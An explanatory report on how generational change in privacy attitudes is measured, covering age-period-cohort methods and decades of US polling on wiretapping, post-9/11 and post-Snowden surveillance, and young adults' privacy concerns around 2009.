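# Generational Change in Privacy Norms and Public Tolerance of AI Monitoring

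## How generational change in privacy attitudes is measured

A privacy norm is a shared expectation about who may watch, record or find out what about whom. For example, guests understand without needing a law that they should not look through a host's bathroom cabinet. Such norms shift, and a common explanation is generational change, in which people who grow up with a technology accept it in a way their parents never did. Cameras, microphones and other sensors connected to artificial intelligence (AI) are now in homes, streets, cars and shops. Will people who grow up with these sensors accept them more than their parents do, and would that weaken a limit on surveillance?

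Public opinion limits surveillance. Voters can make a city council remove cameras, and customers can refuse to buy a device. When American courts decide whether government surveillance counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, they ask whether the person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", and an expectation is harder to call reasonable when few people still hold it. If each generation expects less privacy than the last, these limits could weaken without anyone repealing a law, but if young people just become warier with age, the limits will stay about the same. A single poll that finds young people more accepting of surveillance is consistent with both explanations.

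### What people are accepting, and what counts as accepting it

Tolerance means saying that a form of monitoring is acceptable, as when a parent tells an interviewer that cameras on the school bus are fine. Resignation means disliking monitoring but believing that nothing can be done about it. For example, someone may resent a weather app for tracking their location but tap "accept" because they believe some company will get the data anyway. Tolerant and resigned people behave identically, so a researcher who counts only downloads or sales cannot tell them apart. Habituation means reacting less to monitoring after living with it, as when an office worker stops noticing the camera in the lobby.

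State monitoring is done by governments and police, for example with a camera that records the license plate of every passing car. Commercial monitoring is done by companies, for example with a supermarket loyalty card that logs each purchase. A person can welcome one and object to the other, so answers to a question about "surveillance" in general are hard to interpret. Ambient AI sensing can be either kind. It uses cameras, microphones and other sensors in everyday surroundings, along with software that automatically interprets their output. A doorbell camera, for instance, can distinguish a courier from a stranger and send the owner an alert.

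Survey results also depend on how researchers find respondents. In a repeated cross-section, interviewers ask a new sample of the population the same question each time, while in a panel study they return to the same people. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer online surveys, not a type of panel study. These volunteers may differ from everyone else in how much they mind sharing personal information, which would bias surveys about privacy.

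### Age, period and cohort

Age, period and cohort effects can each make attitudes differ between people or change over time. An age effect comes from a person's stage of life and fades or grows as they get older. For example, someone with children, a mortgage and a medical history may have more to guard than a student. A period effect changes the attitudes of people of all ages at about the same time, and might follow a terrorist attack or a spying scandal. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born in different years.

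Cohort effects matter for long-run forecasts because of cohort replacement, the change in a population's average opinion as older people die and younger people reach adulthood. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, credit the demographer Norman Ryder with the observation that made the idea famous in 1965, that a society can change massively even if no individual in it changes. Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from?*, complained that most people who discuss public opinion overlook this and assume that it changes only when individuals change their minds.

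The claim about children and AI sensors is a type of cohort claim that James A. Davis, the sociologist who founded the General Social Survey, called the "tree ring" hypothesis. *Did Growing Up In The 1960's Leave a Permanent Mark on Attitudes* (Davis, 2002) divides the popular version into four claims: attitudes set during adolescence, they reflect the surroundings of those years, shocks in those years leave a permanent mark, and later experience may shift everyone but preserves the differences between cohorts. Someone could accept the first two claims and doubt the others.

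### Why one survey cannot separate them

In a hypothetical 2026 poll, 30% of 25-year-olds and 10% of 65-year-olds say a landlord may put an AI camera in the hallway. That is a gap of 20 percentage points between people born 40 years apart, or an average of half a point per birth year.

Suppose the gap comes from aging, and people's acceptance falls by half a percentage point each year. Today's 25-year-olds, who are at 30%, will be at 25% when they are 35 and at 10% when they are 65. If each new group of 25-year-olds also starts at 30% and the mix of ages stays the same, the national figure does not change.

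Now suppose the gap comes from birth year, with each later birth year adding half a point and nobody changing their mind. Today's 25-year-olds would still be at 30% in 2066. The 25-year-olds of 2036 would be at 35% and those of 2046 at 40%, and the national figure would rise by half a point a year for as long as this pattern continued. Both suppositions match the 2026 poll exactly.

A second poll in 2036 would distinguish those two explanations, since one predicts 30% among the new 25-year-olds and the other 35%. But a result of 35% would also fit a third explanation, in which aging lowers each group's percentage by half a point a year while events raise every group's by the same amount.

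| Reading | Each year of age | Each calendar year | Each later birth year | 25-year-olds in 2036 | People born in 2001, in 2036 | National figure by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aging | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 25% | Flat |
| Birth year | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 35% | 30% | Up 5 points |
| Aging plus events | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 35% | 30% | Up 5 points |

The last two rows agree on every group in every year, and no number of further polls will split them. The reason is an identity:

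age = year − birth year

Write the model as a sum of three straight lines:

acceptance = constant + α × age + π × year + γ × birth year

Adding any number k to the age slope α, subtracting k from the period slope π, and adding k to the cohort slope γ changes the prediction by k × (age − year + birth year). The bracket is always zero, so every prediction stays the same. With k = −0.5, the "birth year" row of the table becomes the "aging plus events" row. Sociologists call this the identification problem, and several generations of statistical work have not solved it.

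Neither a single cross-sectional survey nor a panel can separate the effects of age, period and cohort. Fosse and Winship note that a single cross-section measures the age slope minus the cohort slope (α − γ), while a panel that follows one cohort measures the age slope plus the period slope (α + π). A researcher who tracks a thousand people from one cohort for 20 years and finds that they become warier therefore cannot tell whether the cause was aging or changing times. Bigger samples do not help either, because this is a problem of identification. A companion article, *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (Fosse and Winship 2019), distinguishes such problems, which would remain with an infinite sample, from problems of inference, which come from limited samples.

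The two readings fit the same observations and give the same straight-line forecasts while the trends hold, but their forecasts differ if the trends break. In the "birth year" row, people formed their view early and kept it, so acceptance lasts. In the "aging plus events" row, acceptance depends on events continuing to push it up. If that push stops, the national figure stops rising, and each living person grows more guarded from then on.

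### What repeated surveys can measure

The age-period-cohort identification problem affects only the linear part of each effect, so analysts can still estimate bends and jumps. If acceptance rises sharply in one year at every age and then resumes its earlier rate of change, an analyst can attribute the rise to that year. Analysts can also estimate two sums of slopes. Age plus period (α + π) is how fast a given cohort's attitudes change, and cohort plus period (γ + π) is how fast attitudes at a fixed age, such as 25, change from one year to the next.

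Given those two sums, a modest assumption can narrow the possible slopes considerably. In the last two rows of the table, acceptance is flat within cohorts and rises half a point a year among 25-year-olds. Suppose an analyst assumes that events have raised acceptance by between zero and 0.2 points a year. The age slope must then lie between −0.2 and zero, and the cohort slope between 0.3 and 0.5. Fosse and Winship recommend this bounding method. Its advantage is that the assumption is explicit, so critics can dispute it.

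The workhorse, though, is a simpler split of total change into two parts: change within cohorts and change from cohort replacement. Glenn Firebaugh devised the standard version, and Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, give it in a form that anyone with a spreadsheet could follow. Fit a regression that predicts the answer from survey year and birth year. Then:

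change within cohorts = slope for survey year × years between the first and last survey

change from replacement = slope for birth year × rise in respondents' average birth year

In the "birth year" row of the hallway example, the survey-year slope is zero and the birth-year slope is 0.5. Average birth year rises by ten over the decade, so replacement contributes five points and change within cohorts contributes nothing. In the "aging" row, a loss of half a point per year of age is the same as −0.5 per survey year and +0.5 per birth year, because age is survey year minus birth year. The formula therefore returns −5 within cohorts and +5 from replacement, which sum to zero. Replacement is positive even though the example contains no lasting difference between cohorts, because wary old people keep leaving the population and relaxed young people keep entering it. Kranjac and Wagmiller note that,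 in general, the replacement part mixes cohort and age effects, and the part within cohorts mixes period and age effects.

NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey, a repeated cross-section of American adults, since 1972. The share of respondents who called sex between two adults of the same sex "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. In a linear decomposition of that increase, change within cohorts accounted for 27.2 points and the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones accounted for 17.4, leaving a small remainder that the linear model doesn't capture.

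Between 1973 and 1991, acceptance rose by only 3.5 points. Cohort replacement added 4.8 points, while change within cohorts subtracted 4.6. An observer in 1991 could have concluded that young people start out accepting and become less so with age. Over the next 27 years, however, the same cohorts became more accepting, by 9.6 points up to 2002 and 21.0 points after that. Either aging had not caused the earlier decline, or a later influence outweighed its effect. The same ambiguity arises now when young adults become less accepting of some form of monitoring over a few years.

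Kranjac and Wagmiller also reran the analysis with controls for race, education, religious attendance and other traits, and the part of the change attributed to generational replacement shrank by 46%. Much of what looks like a difference between generations can be a difference in traits such as college attendance.

### Weather and climate

Davis called change within cohorts "weather" and change from one cohort to the next "climate". In *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, he applied this distinction to 42 General Social Survey questions on crime, free speech, politics, race, religion and sex, from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. He sorted respondents into five-year age bands and four periods about five years apart, so that he could compare each band with the next older band in the following period, which covered roughly the same birth years. For instance,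 72% of people aged 20 to 24 in 1972–74 would let a communist make a speech, compared with 68% of people from the same birth years interviewed about five years later.

On that question, change within cohorts and the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones nearly cancelled out in the late 1970s. Davis measured change on a scale of association from −1 to 1, where a value is roughly double the equivalent difference in percentage points. Change within cohorts was −0.080 and replacement was +0.065, for a total of −0.015.

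Across the 42 questions, Davis compared cohort replacement to a tortoise and change within cohorts to a hare. The replacement effects were small, but 88% of them pointed in a liberal direction, and a question with a relatively large replacement effect in one period tended to have one in the next. Changes within cohorts were often larger, but they split almost evenly between liberal and conservative and reversed themselves. Over 15 years, replacement prevailed on race, sex and free speech. On crime, people of all cohorts grew more punitive, which outweighed the effect of replacement.

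Free speech is probably the closest topic to privacy on the list, since both concern what the majority may do to an unpopular person. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, and about 47 years later only a quarter did. The Economist's more recent *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reported that views within each birth cohort had hardly moved, and that nearly all of the change came from younger cohorts replacing older ones.

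The sociologist Michael Hout ran the broadest test in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (2022). He analyzed every General Social Survey question asked at least four times over at least 20 years between 1972 and 2018, which came to 283 variables after he combined some. For each, he estimated how far answers varied by birth cohort with survey year held fixed, and by survey year with cohort held fixed. The difference between cohorts was larger for 195 variables (69%). Americans born in the 1980s and 1990s were more liberal than those born before 1930 on 60% of the variables and more conservative on 5%. Within cohorts, answers became more liberal over time on 48% of the variables and more conservative on 11%.

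This gives a rough expectation for any new attitude: slow change across generations usually outweighs short-term shifts in opinion. It is less useful for predicting the direction of change. These studies count a view as liberal if it goes with calling oneself liberal, and a liberal could favor cameras as a protection or oppose them as an intrusion. Hout also warns that the 283 variables are not a random sample of opinions, because the questionnaire still leans toward issues Americans were debating in the early 1970s.

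### Two attitudes that moved differently

Premarital sex and marijuana were both emblems of the 1960s "generation gap", and both became far more acceptable. They got there by different routes.

In the early 1970s, 62% of Americans born before 1915 thought premarital sex was always wrong, while 51% of those born in 1954 thought it was not wrong at all. Hout found no significant change within cohorts after that, and the country liberalized as the older group died. On his scale, where zero means no connection, views on premarital sex scored 0.29 for cohort and 0.07 for survey year. *Changes in American Adults' Sexual Behavior and Attitudes, 1972-2012* (2015) reports that the overall share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 58% in 2010–12, and also attributes the trend toward permissiveness mainly to generation.

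Opinion on marijuana also began with a gap between generations. In 1973, half of the 1954 cohort favored legalization, compared with 20% of all adults. Support then fell in every cohort through the 1980s before rising in every cohort. Overall support went from 17% in 1987 to 67% in 2018. In Hout's data, cohort and survey year scored about equally over the whole span (0.18 and 0.19). Americans born after the 1950s differ little from the 1954 cohort in any given year, so replacing one of these cohorts with the next added almost nothing to support. Felson, Adamczyk and Thomas (2019), in *How and Why Have Attitudes about Cannabis Legalization Changed so Much?*, also found that most of the liberalization took place within cohorts, across races, education levels and parties. They point to falling religious affiliation, a decline in punitiveness and a shift in how the news media framed the subject.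 The sociologist Philip Schwadel, interviewed for the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Changing minds*, argued that support rose too fast for deaths and births to account for it.

The end date of the data can change whether an attitude appears to be driven by birth cohort. Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, analyzed 178 variables up to 2008 and classified attitudes toward marijuana as driven by birth year. By then, the fall in support during the 1980s and the later recovery had probably offset each other within cohorts, leaving only the gap between cohorts visible. He rated attitudes toward premarital sex ambiguous because approval rose with later birth years but fell with age, and the two effects were too close in size to separate by his rule. Of the 34 attitudes in his data that changed enough to study, he judged 16 to be driven by cohort, one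 by age, and the other 17 unclear.

That study also explains why an age effect can leave a national average unchanged. People's attitudes may shift as they get older, but younger people take their place at each age, so the average moves only if the population as a whole gets older. The average age of the adults in its sample had barely changed in three decades. Cohort replacement, by contrast, can move the average even if no individual's attitudes change, because newer generations with different attitudes replace older ones.

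### Where the climate stops changing

A trend across birth cohorts can also stop or reverse. In Davis's study of 42 questions, willingness to let a communist speak rose by 8.8 points for each decade of birth up to 1946, then fell by 4.5 points for each decade after it. The trends on most of the other questions flattened around the same birth year. In *You Would Choose Now*, Downey found a similar flattening in newer data from the survey on whether homeowners may refuse to sell to someone because of race. Support for allowing refusal dropped from about 65% in 1973 to under 20% in 2024, but the trend across cohorts has been essentially flat since those born around 1960. Extrapolating from the first few cohorts to encounter AI sensors could therefore mislead about later ones.

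The evidence that adolescence leaves a permanent mark on attitudes is mixed. Davis tested this idea, the tree ring hypothesis, on 28 questions. People who turned 16 in the 1960s were more liberal than those before them on all 28, as popular belief would suggest, and a 1960s effect remained after he allowed for long-term trends and family background. But people who turned 16 in the 1950s, a decade with a reputation for conformity, were also more liberal than their immediate predecessors on 26 of the questions. Davis also cites a 1987 study by Weil of West Germans who came of age between 1933 and 1949, a period of severe upheaval. They were initially less committed to democratic values than other Germans, but the gap faded over time.

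### What Davis and Hout leave open

Both authors acknowledge that this split has limits. Davis writes that his design separates changes in people's opinions from changes in who makes up the population. It cannot settle whether people changed because they aged or because the times changed, or whether newcomers differ because they are young or because of when they were born. He thought no "statistical hocus pocus" could resolve these questions.

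Hout deliberately left age out of his model because adding it to year and cohort creates the dependency described above, and he says that change within cohorts blends period and aging. He did look for traces of age by testing whether cohorts followed different paths. Only 25 of the 283 variables (9%) clearly showed this, and the strongest were such things as retiring and marrying. The result eases concern about attitudes that rise and fall with life stage, such as one that peaks at 30 and then recedes, but the test can't detect a steady change with age. If people lost exactly half a point with every year of age, as in the hallway example, the year and cohort terms would absorb the loss.

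Davis's remedy was to measure what birth year stands in for. He tried this with education to explain why liberal gains slowed after the 1946 cohort. After he excluded questions on which nearly everyone already agreed, the typical liberal gain per decade of birth was 3.67 points smaller for cohorts born after 1946 than for those born before. Accounting for years of education reduced the gap to 1.78 points. The equivalent for monitoring would be to ask people about their own experiences, such as a camera in the childhood home, a parent who tracked their phone, or an arrest that began with a video, because age alone does not show who has had them.

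## Wiretapping: one question asked since 1974

A survey can reveal generational change only if interviewers keep asking the same question in the same words for years. The General Social Survey did so for one form of surveillance. In 1974 its interviewers began asking Americans, "Everything considered, would you say that you approve or disapprove of wiretapping?" They put the question to 14 samples of adults over 20 years. The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward wiretapping* gives the results, leaving out people with no opinion:

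| Answer (%) | 1974 | 1975 | 1977 | 1978 | 1982 | 1983 | 1985 | 1986 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1993 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 16 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 18 | 23 | 22 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 18 |
| Disapprove | 80 | 80 | 78 | 78 | 77 | 78 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 69 | 72 | 70 | 72 | 76 |

Approval ranged from 16% to 19% up to 1983 and from 20% to 26% between 1985 and 1993. In 1994 it was 18%, two points above where it started. With a sample of 1,000, chance can move a figure near 20% by about two and a half points in either direction, so a change of a point or two between surveys means little. The rise in the mid-1980s was probably real, because all seven surveys from 1985 to 1993 found higher approval than any of the six earlier ones.

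The replacement of older cohorts by younger ones explains little of this. If each later birth year had been half a point more accepting, as in the hallway example, and nobody had changed their mind, approval would have risen by about ten points in 20 years. The drop from 23% to 18% between 1993 and 1994 was also too fast for replacement to explain, since only 2 or 3% of adults are replaced in a year. Either people changed their minds or the two samples differed by chance.

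Attitudes toward free speech, measured in the same survey, show what a generational trend looks like. Between 1974 and 1994, the share of Americans who would let a Communist make a public speech rose from 58.3% to 67.4%, and the share who would let an opponent of religion do so rose from 62.5% to 73.1%. In *Trends in Public Attitudes about Civil Liberties, 1972-2014*, Smith, Son and Schapiro (2015) report that adults under 35 were typically 25 to 35 points more willing than those 65 and over to grant such rights to most of the groups in the survey. They consider cohort replacement a major cause of the rise. For racists, the gap between young and old was much smaller and shrank over time, and support for letting a racist speak went from 61.5% in 1976 to 59.5% in 2014.

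The wiretapping figures look more like those for racist speakers. This suggests that young and old people did not differ much on wiretapping, or that some other change offset their differences. The Sourcebook's table has no figures by age, so it does not show which explanation is right.

NORC's *Repeated Items in the General Social Survey* lists the wiretapping question as discontinued after 1994, when NORC removed many questions from the survey's core. Everyone who answered it was therefore born by 1976, and the series ended before most Americans had e-mail or a cell phone.

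Scholars who looked directly for generational differences in privacy surveys also reached no firm answer. They compared age groups and birth cohorts on two questions that pollsters had repeated over about 30 years. One possibility was that generations differ permanently. Another was that concern about privacy grows in middle age, as people acquire more of a stake in social and economic life. The scholars found some patterns, but thought the data too weak to say whether familiarity with technology makes younger generations less concerned (a cohort effect) or whether everyone's concern declines as they get used to it (a period effect). Either effect would lower the national average.

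### What people picture when they hear "wiretapping"

In 1974, 16% of Americans told the General Social Survey that they approved of wiretapping, while a Harris poll found 63% in favor of federal wiretapping and 28% against. Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, a short history of polling on surveillance, includes the Harris result among the earliest on the subject. Taken separately, the two polls would lead a historian to opposite conclusions about whether most Americans of the Watergate era accepted surveillance.

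The General Social Survey's question does not specify who is listening, to whom, or whether a judge has approved it. A respondent might picture a private detective, or the Watergate burglars who bugged the Democratic Party's headquarters. "Federal" wiretapping probably brought to mind agents pursuing criminals. The two answers are compatible if many people disliked wiretapping in general but made an exception for federal agents.

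Two 1982 surveys showed a similar mismatch. In an NBC News poll, 42% of respondents wanted fewer restrictions on FBI wiretapping, but only 19% of General Social Survey respondents approved of wiretapping at all.

By 2006 pollsters had put many versions of the question to Americans. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts electronic communications for the American government, had been collecting the phone records of millions of people, and newspapers disclosed this in May. Corning and Singer (2008), in *Public Opinion Data on U.S. Attitudes Toward Government Counterterrorism Efforts*, drew on more than 100 surveys from this period. Their review and the General Social Survey's *tapphone* question together give this range for a single year:

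| Pollster, 2006 | Subject of the question | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, December | Government monitoring of "your" calls and e-mails, to curb terrorism | 22% |
| Pew, December | The same, without the word "your" | 34% |
| Gallup, May | A government database of numbers dialed, from phone company records | 43% |
| Harris, July | More monitoring of cell phones and e-mail, in dealing with terrorism suspects | 52% |
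| General Social Survey | Tapping phones when the government suspects an imminent terrorist act | 54% |
| ABC News/Washington Post, May | Analyzing call records for terrorism suspects, without listening to calls | 63% |

Part of the spread arises because the questions cover different practices. Many people who would object to the government listening to their calls may not mind it logging the numbers. The two Pew figures, however, come from a randomized experiment in which half the sample heard "your" and half did not. Removing that word raised support by 12 points. In August 2002, the same experiment produced an 11-point difference. For credit card purchases, the differences were 11 points in 2002 and 16 in 2006.

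Corning and Singer conclude that people accept measures more readily when they expect them to affect someone else. Consistent with this, a long-running poll series by CBS News and the New York Times has found much higher support for monitoring people "the government is suspicious of" than for monitoring "ordinary Americans".

Wording matters less when pollsters describe the same program in similar detail. In early 2006, the debate was about the Bush administration's tapping of calls between Americans and suspected terrorists abroad without court orders. Gallup compared several polling organizations' questions about this and found less variation than might be expected, with the public roughly divided. In one of these polls, by NBC News and the Wall Street Journal, 51% approved and 46% disapproved, according to Mystery Pollster, a website about polling methods.

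The General Social Survey's approval figures of 18% in 1994 and 54% in 2006 are not directly comparable, because the 2006 question began by asking people to suppose that the government suspected an imminent terrorist act. When questions leave out terrorism, approval is close to the old level. In a Cato Institute survey, 24% supported police monitoring of criminal suspects' phone calls without a court order and 76% opposed it. In 2024 the General Social Survey's *emonitor1* question asked whether the government should have the right to monitor e-mails and social media, and about 25% of those who gave an opinion agreed.

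### After September 11

Harris began asking about new police powers on September 19, 2001, eight days after the attacks on New York and Washington, and repeated its questions until July 2006. Interviewers described the powers as ones that police might use against terrorism suspects, and added that these would also affect civil liberties. The table gives the percentage in favor of four of them:

| Power | Sept 2001 | Mar 2002 | Feb 2003 | Feb 2004 | Sept 2004 | June 2005 | Feb 2006 | July 2006 |
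|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring cell phones and e-mail | 54 | 44 | 44 | 36 | 39 | 37 | 44 | 52 |
| Monitoring internet chat rooms | 63 | 55 | 54 | 50 | 59 | 57 | 60 | 62 |
| Monitoring bank and card transactions | 81 | 72 | 67 | 64 | 67 | 62 | 66 | 61 |
| More cameras in public places | 63 | 58 | 61 | 61 | 60 | 59 | 67 | 70 |

Support for monitoring phones and e-mail fell by 10 points in the first six months and by 18 within two and a half years, then recovered almost all of the loss by July 2006. Corning and Singer attribute the upturn mainly to the London Underground bombings of July 2005. The fall and recovery took less than five years, much too fast for cohort replacement, so this was a period effect. An analyst would have seen a lasting return to privacy in the first six surveys alone, or rapid acceptance of surveillance in the last three.

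Support for cameras dropped only slightly after 2001 and ended seven points above its starting level. Corning and Singer think that footage identifying the London bombers may have helped. When CBS News asked in 1998 whether street cameras were a good idea because they might reduce crime, more than half said yes, and the results were similar in 2002. In July 2005, after the London attack, CBS changed "crime" to "the threat of terrorism", and 71% said yes. Because the wording changed just after the attack, the poll cannot show how much either contributed.

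The surge in support hardly extended to monitoring of people's own communications. The share of Americans who would let the government monitor "your" calls and e-mails was 26% in September 2001, 22% in August 2002, 24% in January 2006 and 22% that December. These figures are close to the share that approved of wiretapping in the late 1980s. Support for letting the government monitor "your" credit card purchases fell from 40% to 26%.

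Some of the apparent acceptance in these years may have been resignation. The share of Americans who thought the right to privacy was "basically safe" fell from 34% in July 2002 to 16% in September 2005, while the share who thought it was already lost rose from 24% to 30%. A University of Connecticut poll in 2007 found that more than 80% thought the government was at least somewhat likely to be monitoring ordinary Americans. Most opposed such monitoring but were not particularly worried about it, according to Pacific Standard's *The Privacy Generation*.

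Polls from those years are an uncertain guide to how the attacks affected young people, because most interviewers called only landlines and missed people who had only a cell phone, many of them young adults. Corning and Singer cite a 2007 analysis in which Pew judged that this was not yet distorting results for the whole population but could well be distorting those for young adults. Observers at the time expected that people who came of age during the attacks would be more willing to trade privacy for security. Researchers writing in Pacific Standard tested this expectation about 12 years later, in a poll at the University of Massachusetts Lowell.

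The researchers asked whether the government should investigate possible terrorist threats even if that intrudes on privacy, or stay out of people's private lives even if that limits investigations. Among people over 65, 70% put investigation first, as did 60% of those aged 50 to 64. But 59% of those aged 18 to 29 put privacy first, as did 62% of people who had been in their late teens or early twenties in September 2001. The researchers infer that having to give up privacy after the attacks shaped this generation more than the attacks themselves did.

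The poll contradicts the prediction that this generation would accept more surveillance, but it is weaker evidence for the researchers' own explanation. The people who came of age during the attacks differed by only three points from the 18-to-29 group, some of whom had been in primary school in 2001. A single poll also cannot show whether these respondents would still put privacy first at 65.

### After Snowden

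In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing how much phone and internet data the agency was collecting. The first polls gave conflicting results. The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans oppose, Democrats support NSA surveillance, poll says* (2013) attributed much of the conflict to wording, and noted that this is typical when people have not thought much about a subject. Pew had told respondents that the NSA was using secret court orders to track the phone records of "millions of Americans". Gallup compared this with its own question, which also covered internet communications but mentioned neither court orders nor the number of people affected.

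In July 2013 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of respondents approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data for anti-terrorism purposes and 44% disapproved. Support was weaker in an experiment that asked about a program the government might start rather than one it already had. If people are more willing to endorse surveillance that already exists, a government will find more support if it starts a program before asking the public about it.

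By late 2014, opinion had shifted from fairly clear support to relative disapproval, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Perceptions of Privacy and Security in the Post-Snowden Era*. In early 2015, 52% of Americans worried about government surveillance of personal communications. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Attitudes About Privacy, Security and Surveillance* (2015) reported strong views about control over personal information and freedom from surveillance in daily life, contrary to the common claim that people no longer cared about privacy.

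This shift lasted at least a year and a half, but it barely changed opinion about emergencies. In 2016, when the General Social Survey repeated its question about an imminent terrorist act, 51% of those who gave an opinion said the authorities should have the right to tap phones, compared with 54% in 2006. The three-point fall is close to what chance alone could produce. Also in 2016, 49% agreed, on the survey's *givinfusa* question, that the government should have the right, in the name of national security, to collect information about anyone in the country without their knowledge.

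Young adults were again warier of the government than older adults. Pew Research Center's *Young Americans and privacy* (2013) reports that they were the age group most likely to put protecting privacy ahead of investigating terrorism, and that 55% of them disapproved of the government's data collection. Party loyalty does not explain this, because young adults leaned Democratic and Democrats, with Barack Obama in the White House, were then more supportive of the data collection than Republicans.

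Young adults were more accepting of companies using their personal information. In a Pew survey the year before, 46% of people aged 18 to 29 considered ads targeted with that information a fair trade for a free service, compared with a third of the general public. A single question about "surveillance" in general could have hidden both differences.

### Drift or swings

Each series with fixed wording has moved up and down with little net change, except for those about cameras and bank transactions. Approval of wiretapping rose from 16% to 26%, then fell to 18%. Harris's figure for phones and e-mail fell from 54% to 36%, then rose to 52%. Later polls are also mixed. AP-NORC's *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (2021) found that fewer than three in ten adults accepted warrantless government analysis of internet communications. YouGov (2025) found that 42% would give up some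 privacy for less crime and terrorism, up from 35% in March 2017.

Support therefore seems to have swung around a stable level, which depends on whether the question mentions terrorism, a court or the respondent's own phone. The evidence for this pattern is good for phone calls and e-mail. Support for public cameras may have trended upward, since it was higher five years after the attacks than just after them, but that series is short and ends a year after a bombing in which cameras had proved useful.

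A stable average does not prove that generations agree, because changes within cohorts can offset changes between them, as they nearly did in Davis's free speech figures. For example, younger cohorts might have been more accepting of wiretapping while events made every cohort less accepting.

The gap between young and old in 2013 could be an age effect or a cohort effect, but neither supports the fear that each generation will accept more state surveillance than the last. Cohort replacement will make the country less accepting of security surveillance if young adults stay wary as they age, and the average will stay about where it is if they don't. Ten years after Snowden's disclosures, AP-NORC (2023) found that more Americans favored than opposed them, though nearly half had no opinion, and that support was higher among younger adults. The youngest people polled had been about eight in 2013,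 so a new group of young adults had taken the same side as the last one, which either effect could produce.

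## The first social media generation

The young adults who objected to the NSA's data collection in 2013 were the first people to spend their teens or college years on social networks. For several years, business leaders had described them as not caring about privacy.

In July 2009 Robert Iger, then chief executive of Disney, told a technology conference that media companies would soon track what people did online and sell the results to advertisers. He acknowledged that consumer groups had raised privacy concerns but said they generally came from older people. "Kids don't care," he said, according to International Business Times' *Disney CEO bullish on direct Web marketing to consumers*. He added that when he talked to his own adult children about it, "they can't figure out what I'm talking about."

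On January 8, 2010, Facebook's 25-year-old founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told an awards ceremony audience in San Francisco that people had "really gotten comfortable" sharing more information, more openly, with more people (eWeek, *Facebook CEO*). He called this a social norm that had evolved over time. Johnson (2010), in *Privacy no longer a social norm, says Facebook founder*, took him to mean that people no longer expected privacy, and other reporters wrote that he had declared it dead. Laboratorium's *Things Mark Zuckerberg Has Not Said* (2010), a blog post that checks the coverage against the video, points out that he said neither, only that norms had changed and that Facebook was updating its settings to match. The post criticizes him for conflating changes in norms that happened independently with changes that Facebook had helped to cause.

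The claim looked plausible because young people were sharing so much. Newspapers often reported on students who had posted drunken photos where any employer could find them. Psychologists had also found that people aged 18 to 22 took more risks than those over 24, especially in a group. But this was all evidence about behavior, and few researchers had asked young adults what they thought about privacy.

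### A telephone survey in the summer of 2009

*How Different Are Young Adults from Older Adults* (Hoofnagle, King and colleagues, 2010) reported one of the first surveys to compare young and older adults' concern about privacy. Between June 18 and July 2, 2009, a few weeks before Iger spoke, interviewers telephoned 1,000 American adults who used the internet or e-mail, including 275 on cell phones to reach the many young people without a landline. The researchers grouped respondents by age as 18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–54, 55–64, and 65 and over. They expected fewer young adults than older adults to express concern, but still a majority in most cases.

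| Answer (%) | 18–24 | All ages | 65 and over | Young adults reliably different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law should let people know everything a website knows about them | 62 | 68 | 69 | No |
| A law should make websites and advertisers delete stored information | 88 | 92 | 90 | No |
| People should ask before uploading a recognizable photo of me | 84 | 86 | 88 | No |
| I have refused a business information that seemed unnecessary or too personal | 82 | 88 | 85 | Yes |
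| A company that uses personal information illegally should pay over $2,500 | 54 | 69 | 77 | Yes |
| I never check my credit report | 48 | 19 | 21 | Yes |

"Not reliably different" is a weaker finding than "the same". The survey had only about 140 respondents aged 18 to 24, and in a group that small, chance can move a figure by about eight points in either direction. The six-point difference on the right to know is compatible with no gap or with one of more than ten points. The survey does, however, rule out Iger's claim that young people as a group don't care.

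Some of the real differences look like age effects. Almost half of the youngest group never checked a credit report, compared with 14% of those aged 25 to 34. The researchers point out that credit reports start to matter when people buy homes and hold credit cards their parents haven't cosigned. Support for the largest fine rose more gradually with age, from 54% in the youngest group to 79% among those aged 55 to 64, a pattern that could come from age or birth year. Young adults were more likely to say that a company should face no punishment beyond a fine, although only 7% of them did.

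The interviewers then read nine statements about privacy law and asked whether each was true. One was that a website with a privacy policy cannot share your information without permission. Another was that a pizza company cannot sell the phone number you gave when ordering. All nine were false, so people who answered "true" were overestimating their legal protection. Young adults averaged 1.12 correct answers on the five online statements, compared with 1.61 for everyone else, and 0.9 on the four offline statements, compared with 1.8.

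Hoofnagle and colleagues suggest that this ignorance, rather than indifference, may be an important reason why so many young people disclosed so much. The idea is reasonable, but they did not test whether better-informed young adults disclosed less. People aged 55 to 64 had no reputation for oversharing, yet 39% of them got every online statement wrong, compared with 42% of young adults.

### Targeted advertising

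Iger's remark was about advertising. He told the conference that if Disney knew someone had looked at five cars online, it could show that person a 30-second car commercial. In the 2009 survey, 55% of young adults said they did not want websites to tailor ads to their interests, and 54% said the same about news, but only 37% objected to tailored discounts. Older groups were more likely to object.

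Many young adults who had liked the idea of tailored ads rejected them once interviewers explained where the information would come from. If the website would follow what they did on its own pages, 67% said no. The share rose to 86% if it would follow them on other websites, and to 90% if it would follow them offline, for instance in stores.

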